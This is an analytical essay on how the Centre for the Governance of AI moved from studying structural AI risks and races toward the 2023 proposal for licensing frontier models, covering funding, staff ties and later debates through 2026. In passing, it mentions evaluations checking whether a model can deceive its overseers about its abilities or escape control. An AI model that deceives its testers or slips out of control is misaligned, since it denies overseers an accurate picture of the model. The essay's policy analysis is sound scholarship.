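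The paper came out of a circle of people who had worked together for years, some of whom AI companies had since hired. Leung had managed projects at GovAI, and O'Keefe had led its work on the Windfall Clause, before the paper listed them as OpenAI employees. Eleven of the 24 authors, including five of the six lead authors (all but Barnhart), are in GovAI's list of publications for 2021. Hadfield and Horvitz, for example, had written with Dafoe on cooperative AI. These earlier ties make it less likely that the companies planted the proposal, but they also mean that the paper had fewer independent critics among its authors than its list of 22 institutions suggests.

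Staff continued to leave for AI companies. Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president, and Emma Bluemke, who ran research management, later joined Anthropic too. Former fellows went to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also to the UK AI Safety Institute, RAND and the AI Now Institute, which often criticises the industry. Lennart Heim left for RAND. A researcher who might want a job at a laboratory has a reason not to annoy it, even if nobody says so. This effect cannot be measured from GovAI's documents.

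### Money and stated purpose

GovAI had much the same funders before and after the change. Open Philanthropy supported the Oxford team in 2018 and was still the largest funder in 2023. By July 2022 it had given the independent centre nearly $3 million, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. The entry also lists more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, so Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the total from these three funders. In 2023 GovAI spent $3.9 million, and it expected a new grant from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two more years.

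A constant source of money can't explain the change unless the donors came to want something different. GovAI's reports name donors and sums but don't describe any conditions on what it studied. Open Philanthropy might have preferred policy work by 2023. The white paper's acknowledgements list its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser among the people who gave comments, but that doesn't show that Open Philanthropy commissioned the paper. GovAI saw a risk in depending on so few donors and planned to hire a fundraiser in 2024.

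The centre's policy against company money also allowed donations from people who had invested in AI companies. One donor, Jaan Tallinn, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. This linked the centre financially to the industry, although Tallinn is better known for warning about extreme risks from AI than for promoting the technology.

GovAI's statements of purpose changed more than its donors did. In 2020, Dafoe guessed that most of the research's value came from things other than its findings. In the report for 2021, Garfinkel wrote that the mission had not changed and that GovAI was "still building a global research community" to help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI. He planned an annual conference and research prizes, and wanted to bridge the gap between research and policy. In the report on 2023, he described the mission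 as helping "key institutions make better decisions", which he said GovAI had been pursuing since 2016. Anderljung similarly said in summer 2023 that his team tried to work out what governments and leading developers should do, including detailed advice on plans they already had. In its report for 2024, GovAI kept this mission and said it would do more work tailored to US policymakers.

Garfinkel's later version makes the history look smoother than it was. A community of researchers might help institutions decide well, so the two purposes are compatible, but the emphasis moved partly from the researchers to the people they advise. The 2023 report still lists training people as one of two methods, alongside research and advice, and the fellowships were growing fast. In early 2023 GovAI also piloted an eight-week course on AI for current and future US policy staff, which served both aims.

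Garfinkel and Anderljung each described the years before 2023 as preparation. Garfinkel wrote that GovAI had in many ways been getting ready for this moment for years. Anderljung said that it felt like "go time" and that he would gladly trade an hour from two years earlier for an hour now. Their description fits some of the earlier work, including the survey of US powers and the research on access to models. Studies of how states build reputations for resolve, and of the failed plans for atomic control after 1945, instead prepared GovAI for discussions of agreements between great powers.

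### Something to regulate

The last explanation is that a small group can hope to influence frontier models more easily than an AI race. A frontier model has an identifiable developer, with a known location and computing costs, while a race consists of what every participant expects the others to do. People who want results will tend to work on the model, even if they think the race matters just as much.

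When asked why there was now more of a policy agenda, Anderljung answered that the problem had become clearer. If more computing power keeps producing more capable systems, then people know which systems to worry about, roughly how developers will train them, and which "handful" of organisations are involved. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that earlier thinkers hadn't known what the technology would look like, but that now one could point and say, "That. We want to regulate that." Anderljung agreed. He and his colleagues made the same point when they listed the assumptions behind their proposal, writing that if advanced models need large resources, that "makes it easier to regulate frontier AI".

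The fact that AI models have owners doesn't explain the timing by itself, because they had owners in 2018 too. Dafoe's agenda even began with a single laboratory on the verge of a breakthrough. But in 2018 a legislator would have had to write a law about an unknown kind of system. By 2023 large language models had shown that a general method, applied with more computing power and data, produced broad abilities. Legislators could therefore draft a rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations before anyone had built a model that reached it. The new models mattered to GovAI partly because governments could regulate them, so technology and tractability are closer to one explanation than two.

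Besides ease, Anderljung gave other reasons for choosing frontier models. He thought a small number of systems would pose much of the risk, with most other AI products built on top of them. He also thought existing efforts would neglect that risk, since lawmakers tend to write rules for particular uses, such as AI in hiring or policing. Effective altruists commonly use scale, neglect and tractability to choose what to work on, and most of GovAI's funding came from donors close to that movement. Anderljung didn't say he was applying those tests, but his reasons match them closely.

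He also still worried about races. He told Rodriguez that if competition alone decided what companies built, the result would be far from the best one. In the Industrial Revolution, he said, competition between states had pushed them to do some good things, such as educating their people. He doubted that AI would work the same way, because the winners might be those who moved fast with systems nobody fully understands. He saw regulation as a partial answer, since a legal minimum for safety would protect careful companies from losing to careless ones. This applies the structural argument of 2019 within one country, using licences to change every company's incentives at once.

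He worried more about competition between states, which he said have no higher authority to ask for help. In the interview he proposed measures for companies, including checks by cloud providers on who was buying large amounts of computing power. For states, he mainly hoped that rules would spread from big markets such as the EU, a process called the Brussels effect that he had studied in 2022.

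## What the change left out

Anderljung and colleagues describe the severe harms they want to prevent as "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". They cite two sources for the phrase, the May 2023 paper on model evaluation and the 2019 article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that misuse and accident were too narrow a pair of categories. The white paper cites that article nowhere else. Its text never uses the word "structural" or mentions a race between developers.

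"Frontier AI Regulation" was deliberately narrow, and its authors wrote that it covered "a specific subset of concerns". They can't have overlooked the wider argument. Dafoe gave them feedback, and Anton Korinek, one of the six lead authors, had written a study with the economist Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the distribution of income, which Dafoe cited in 2018 when he discussed inequality.

### What survived from 2018 and 2019

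The table lists Dafoe's four routes to catastrophe, the two directions of causation in the 2019 article, and one more worry from the abstract of the 2018 agenda, that a few firms could dominate the world market for AI.

| Earlier concern | In the July 2023 paper | What remains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting totalitarian rule (2018) | Reduced | A warning that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to restrict models |
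| War between great powers (2018) | Absent | The phrase "global security", with no account of how AI might lead to a war |
| AI whose aims don't match human values (2018) | Kept | Tests for deception and loss of control, and a call for the best available alignment techniques |
| Erosion of values through competition (2018) | Absent | Nothing |
| A few firms dominating the market (2018) | Reduced | A warning that licensing could have this effect |
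| Competition makes AI unsafe (2019) | Reduced | Rules that bind every frontier developer, without the race that would explain why they need binding |
| AI makes society less stable (2019) | Nearly absent | One passage on institutions and incentives |

The one concern marked as kept has changed too. In 2018 Dafoe thought misaligned AI was much more dangerous if laboratories were racing. In 2023 loss of control is a risk testers look for in a model, for example by checking whether it can deceive them about its abilities. This is more precise, and a regulator can act on it, but the white paper does not explain why a company might be tempted to skip the check.

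Dafoe called his four risks negative externalities, and Anderljung and colleagues want guardrails so that innovation doesn't impose "excessive negative externalities on society". In the white paper, a developer harms the public, while in the agenda competitors also harm one another, because when one hurries, the others lose more by being cautious. A legislator can write a rule against the harm to the public without a theory of the pressure between competitors, which may be why Anderljung and colleagues felt no need to include one.

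The white paper covers less than the 2018 agenda, but it gives a central place to a danger that was marginal there. Its first example of a dangerous capability is enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon. None of Dafoe's four catastrophes involves a lone attacker or a small group. He mostly left such threats to a list of further reading, which included the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. He also described many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of the ones that worried him.

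The treatment of rival states changed the most. The agenda treats a rival as a government that fears you and might agree with you on standards and inspections. The white paper treats rivals mainly as potential thieves of the technology, and warns that dangerous abilities could reach "unregulable actors like criminals and adversary governments". It does discuss international cooperation, but the United States or Britain would act first, and "allies and partners" could later build an international regime with them. A footnote suggests that this might involve a standards body, trade agreements for AI goods that meet safety standards, or cheap access to AI for developing countries that help to control its spread, an arrangement countries have used for nuclear technology. The plan gives no role to China, which was the subject of much of GovAI's early research.

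Some of the older thinking survives in the section on risk assessment. Anderljung and colleagues write there that understanding a model's capabilities is not enough, and that regulation must continuously map how those capabilities interact with "wider systems of institutions and incentives". This is in keeping with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thinking. But none of the four minimum standards assigns anyone to do this mapping, and the accompanying example, persuasive text used for targeted misinformation, is a case of misuse. Anderljung and colleagues also list GovAI's old question about attackers and defenders among their uncertainties, because how dangerous a capability is depends on whether it helps one side more than the other.

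Totalitarianism shows why some of the earlier concerns were hard to carry over into frontier model regulation. Dafoe's agenda listed six things that AI might change and that help determine whether a country stays democratic: who controls wealth, and the tools for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Some could help citizens. With good enough software, for instance, an American voter could promise to back a third-party candidate if 40 per cent of the electorate did the same. Whether such tools strengthen a dictator or his opponents depends on who has them and what the law allows. A tester who examines one model before release can measure how persuasive it is, but not which side it will help.

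### A case in which every model passes

The white paper's procedure can be applied to Dafoe's standard example, the search for hidden nuclear submarines. The countries, companies and numbers here are invented.

Country B keeps four missile submarines at sea. As long as one survives an attack, B can retaliate, so its enemy, country A, has no reason to strike. A has a 20 per cent chance of locating any given submarine. If those chances are independent, A has a 0.16 per cent chance (0.2⁴) of locating all four. Then A's navy buys three AI systems, each from a different company. One analyses satellite images, another detects submarines in undersea recordings, and the third combines the results. A's chance of locating any given submarine rises to 70 per cent, and its chance of locating all four rises to 24 per cent.

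In a crisis, B now has to consider that it might lose its whole force if it waits. That gives it a reason to disperse its missiles, threaten early or even fire first. A can see this, so it has a reason to move before B does. Neither government wants a war, and no AI system controls a weapon. B might build four more submarines. That would reduce the chance of losing them all to about 6 per cent, which is still 36 times what it was at the start, and A might see the new submarines as preparations to attack.

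Most of the software would fall outside the white paper's rules, which cover foundation models. One way it suggests to tell a foundation model from a narrow one is by the breadth of its training data, and it gives weather data as an example of data that is too narrow. Sonar recordings are presumably too narrow as well. But suppose the third system, which combines everything, is a general-purpose model large enough for the rules to apply, and its developer follows all four minimum standards.

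1. Testers assess the model and find that it can't design a pathogen, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its overseers. It is also highly controllable, since it does exactly what the navy asks.
2. Outside experts try to make it misbehave and fail.
3. The assessment finds no severe risk, so the developer may sell the model with no extra restrictions under these rules. If it checked its customers' identities anyway, it would find the armed forces of its own country.
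4. Every three months the developer repeats a lighter assessment and finds the same abilities. The danger has grown because A has bought more sensors and B has found out about them, and neither fact is about the model.

A determined assessor could object at the first step that the ability to find submarines might count as dangerous, since it adds a good deal to what the navy could do before. The phrase "global security" and the passage on incentives would support this objection. The definition of severe harm counts against it, because looking for enemy submarines is a navy's ordinary job and is neither an accident nor an obvious misuse.

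Even if the assessor won the argument, the rules would do little good, because the developer would withhold its model and the navy would go to another supplier or build its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described this situation, in which the level of risk stays about the same after one party changes its behaviour. To reduce the risk, A and B would have to make an agreement, such as to leave certain areas of ocean alone, and find a way to check that the other is keeping it. A regulator of AI companies in A has no power to make that agreement, and it answers to a government that wants the submarines found.

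Nobody knows how likely such a case is, and submarines may remain hard to find whatever software a navy buys. AI could also help B hide its submarines, or help both countries verify an agreement, a use of surveillance that Dafoe raised in the agenda. The example shows a gap in rules that cover one model at a time, but not how large the gap is.

The agenda also describes a similar case that really happened. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades, and the American stock market suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Many fast programs were reacting to one another, and a test of any one of them on its own could easily have missed the problem. Automatic safety mechanisms ended the fall before people could step in. Unlike the submarine case, this structural risk was one that a domestic regulator could address through ordinary law, because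 a stock exchange has an owner and its rules apply to everyone who trades there.

### Regulation as a structural remedy

The best defence of the white paper is that licensing frontier models is itself a structural remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had named domestic regulation as the usual remedy of this kind, because it consists of rules that everyone knows about and accepts, "even if begrudgingly". If the law had required every company testing self-driving cars to leave the emergency brake on, Uber's engineers would have had no competitive reason to switch it off, because their rivals' cars would have braked just as often. Similarly, a company that did its safety tests properly would not fall behind its licensed competitors, because they would have to pass the same tests before release.

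Anderljung and colleagues also share the 2019 article's worry about regulators without enough money or expertise. They consider an existing American scheme that places technologists as advisers in Congress a promising start, but unlikely to be enough. Their standard on outside scrutiny changes incentives too, because it brings in people who gain nothing from an early launch, provided the developer doesn't choose them for their leniency.

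On this view, GovAI's researchers were still taking the structural approach in 2023, but had found a form of it that a parliament could pass. Anderljung's support for a legal minimum in his 2023 interview shows that at least one lead author had the argument in mind.

The defence holds for competition between companies in one country. Two things weaken it, both because the white paper proposes regulation without explaining the structural risk that regulation would address.

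One thing the change left out was the possible benefit of slowing down. Anderljung and colleagues put slower innovation first on their list of unintended consequences. They hope that clear rules will limit the slowdown by targeting few systems and by letting smaller companies build on models that others have already checked. Someone who thinks developers are in a race would count at least some of the slowdown as a benefit, because racing laboratories are short of time. The only practice in the white paper that is directly about pace is avoiding large jumps in capability, and the authors leave it for later.

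The other question is who must obey. A rule meant to protect the public from an unsafe product works in any country that enforces it, but a rule meant to calm a race has to bind the racers, wherever they are. The white paper discusses this as regulatory flight, the danger that companies will move to places with lighter rules. It proposes regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is, because companies want customers in big markets. This should work for a company that sells a chatbot, but it wouldn't affect a foreign military laboratory or a foreign company that keeps its best model for its own use.

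In 2018, Dafoe had considered a similar problem, with taxes instead of safety rules. If AI made a few companies very rich and governments wanted to tax them to support displaced workers, the companies might move, and countries might compete to tax them least. He asked whether governments could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to prevent this, or whether AI companies were too tied to particular places to leave. Anderljung and colleagues rely mostly on the second possibility, that markets keep companies from moving, and leave possible international agreements to later work.

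The white paper therefore kept the 2019 article's concern that competition makes AI unsafe, but only the part that one government can deal with. It left out competition between states, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called the harder problem. It also dropped nearly all of their other concern, that AI which works as intended can make society less stable. Anderljung and colleagues think carefully about how power moves between groups only when they consider the side effects of their own proposal.

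### Licensing and concentrated power

*Frontier AI Regulation* warns that a licensing scheme could centralise power in the companies that hold licences. The 2018 agenda helps explain why this matters, since Dafoe expected the AI market to concentrate even without regulation. A company with a good AI product attracts customers, whose data improves the product. Building the system costs a lot, but serving each additional user costs little. Dafoe already saw one dominant search engine, one social network and one online marketplace, and he expected a larger share of income to go to the owners of capital.

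A licence adds another fixed cost to such a market. The harm depends on the size of the companies it covers. Suppose that tests, audits and paperwork cost $20 million for each model, an invented figure. A training run at the white paper's example threshold would cost about $100 million in computing, so the licence would add a fifth. This is a nuisance, but a company that can raise $100 million can probably raise another $20 million. The usual complaint that licensing crushes small competitors is weak at this level, because there are none, and university laboratories and small firms would be exempt.

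If the threshold halved every year to keep up with better algorithms, then after three years, at unchanged prices, the computing for a run at the threshold would cost $12.5 million, less than the licence. Lowering the threshold would keep the rule effective, but it would also bring in the companies least able to pay for a licence. Cheaper tests would help, and the white paper calls for evaluations that are efficient and need little human input. It also mentions subsidies for smaller developers, which would matter more in the third year than in the first.

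Anderljung and colleagues also propose that someone should have the power to stop licensed companies from abusing their position, and that governments should support wide access to low-risk AI systems with large benefits. They point to a review of the market for foundation models that Britain's competition authority had just begun. These suggestions are sensible, but they are not part of the licensing scheme, and another agency would have to carry them out.

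A competition authority might also disagree with the safety regulator. In the 2013 race model, developers take more care when there are fewer of them, so a safety regulator could welcome a market with three well-run companies when a competition authority would probably want ten. Someone worried about oligopoly or authoritarian rule would side with the competition authority, and someone worried about a race might not. This is a version of the tension between security and freedom in Dafoe's agenda, and Anderljung and colleagues also face it when they ask what "minimum regulatory powers" would be effective.

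Power could also concentrate in the government, which might abuse its ability to hold back a model. The authors ask who should hold that authority and what checks it needs, but don't answer. The agenda at least listed the traditional checks, including free elections, an independent judiciary, protected political speech and the division of powers. The secret licence order against Anthropic in June 2026, though very different from the white paper's scheme, suggests that the question deserved more than the paragraph they gave it.

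Licensing on the terms proposed in 2023 would probably have added little to the concentration that the economics of AI was already producing. The danger would have come later, if the rules had spread to smaller models or officials had grown used to deciding which companies could compete.

### A reasonable division of labour?

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their proposal would leave many harms unaddressed, and they welcomed work by others on strengthening society against dangerous capabilities.

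There are good reasons for this division. A legislator can pass a law about tests for dangerous capabilities without first settling how AI will affect nuclear strategy or wages. A proposal that tried to settle all of it would have been longer, vaguer and harder for 24 people to agree on. "Frontier AI Regulation" also argued that setting up a regulatory system is slow while AI progress is fast, so uncertainty about the best approach should not delay a start. Structural risk is a difficult subject too, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves wrote that the impact of technological change is very hard to predict, and a regulator can't do much with a prediction nobody trusts. GovAI later published work on jobs and on how society could adapt, so its programme was broader than its best-known paper.

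The case against the change is that a division of labour works only if someone else studies the questions GovAI left. In 2018 Dafoe advised researchers to choose questions that were important, tractable and neglected. He expected questions to be neglected if they didn't add directly to anybody's profit or power, as with many global and long-term issues, or if they fell outside the interests of established research fields. AI's effect on relations between nuclear powers still fitted that description in the summer of 2023, while the regulation of frontier models was being discussed by ministers, senators and the heads of the largest AI companies. By Dafoe's criteria, GovAI moved toward the more tractable question as it was becoming less neglected.

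Topics neglected at GovAI were not necessarily neglected elsewhere. Scholars of nuclear strategy had begun to study AI before the agenda came out, and Dafoe cited several of them, including Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND. Such scholars may have lacked a connection to the officials who were writing AI policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had wanted to bring social scientists and historians into that discussion. The white paper had political scientists and economists among its authors, but its subject was the model.

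Institutions can also make a temporary choice of scope permanent. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that, in designing a regulatory system for AI, "timing and path dependency matter greatly". Path dependency means that early decisions limit later ones. A regulator that begins by testing models will hire people who test models, collect data about models and ask its legislature for better powers over models. Laws adopted since then already show the pattern. California's SB 53 defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial damage, and requires developers to consider how their own models might contribute. Under that law, no company would have an incident to report if better sensors and software made a nuclear crisis more likely.

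How persuasive this is depends on what one expects AI to be like. Someone who thinks the largest danger is a single very capable system that helps terrorists or escapes control should accept the narrowing, because the white paper addresses that danger directly and in more detail than anyone had before, but it leaves a large gap for someone who expects many ordinary systems to change the economy and the military balance. The 2018 agenda gave the two possibilities roughly equal standing. Nothing had ruled out the second by July 2023, although large language models had made the first easier to picture.

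The omission seems fair for a single paper. Leaving out competition between states is harder to justify, because the proposal's success depends on how states compete. A country that believes it is in a race for survival will not hold back its leading developer for long, however good the tests are.

### The missing subjects return, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence explicitly set structural risks aside and concentrated on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment, partly because a developer acting alone can do less about structural risks, which often call for new norms or institutions. Allan Dafoe co-wrote it, as did Lewis Ho, who had worked on the white paper. The choice makes sense for engineers at one company. But Dafoe, who did most to introduce the idea of structural risk, has now co-written at least two influential papers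 that leave it to others, including the 2023 paper on model evaluation.

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues took up the neglected subject of structural risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. One co-author, David Krueger, had criticised the division into accident and misuse two years earlier. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Because people can withhold their work, money or service, those in charge have to take some account of what they want. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, that pressure weakens, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

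The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and a government that no longer depends on taxes from wages would have less reason to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues thought the result could be an irreversible loss of human influence, which they considered an existential catastrophe. This scenario combines two of the four risks Dafoe described in 2018: a dictator no longer needing his soldiers' consent, and competition rewarding whoever gives up human goals to keep pace.

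The argument is conceptual, with no estimate of how fast or likely the process is. Its weakest point may be the assumption that people would not use their remaining power, such as votes and property, to protect themselves. But it describes a danger that no evaluation of a single model would detect, because AI accountants that are honest, accurate and controllable would pass every test in the white paper, even if there were a million of them.

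Leaders of AI companies later revived the concern about racing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In 2018 Dafoe had thanked Amodei for his comments on an agenda that asked how to keep firms and countries from racing each other, and by 2026 Amodei was leading one of the companies in the race.

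The evaluators are a stronger version of the white paper's standard on outside scrutiny. The other two steps go beyond it. Coordination on pace is based on the view that speed itself is a danger, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had listed slower innovation as a drawback. It might also need a law, because rival companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, while a government can openly impose the same delay on all of them. Global cooperation returns to the bargaining between states that took up much of the 2018 agenda.

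ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Committing to the evaluators is the only one of Amodei's three steps that a company can take without its rivals.
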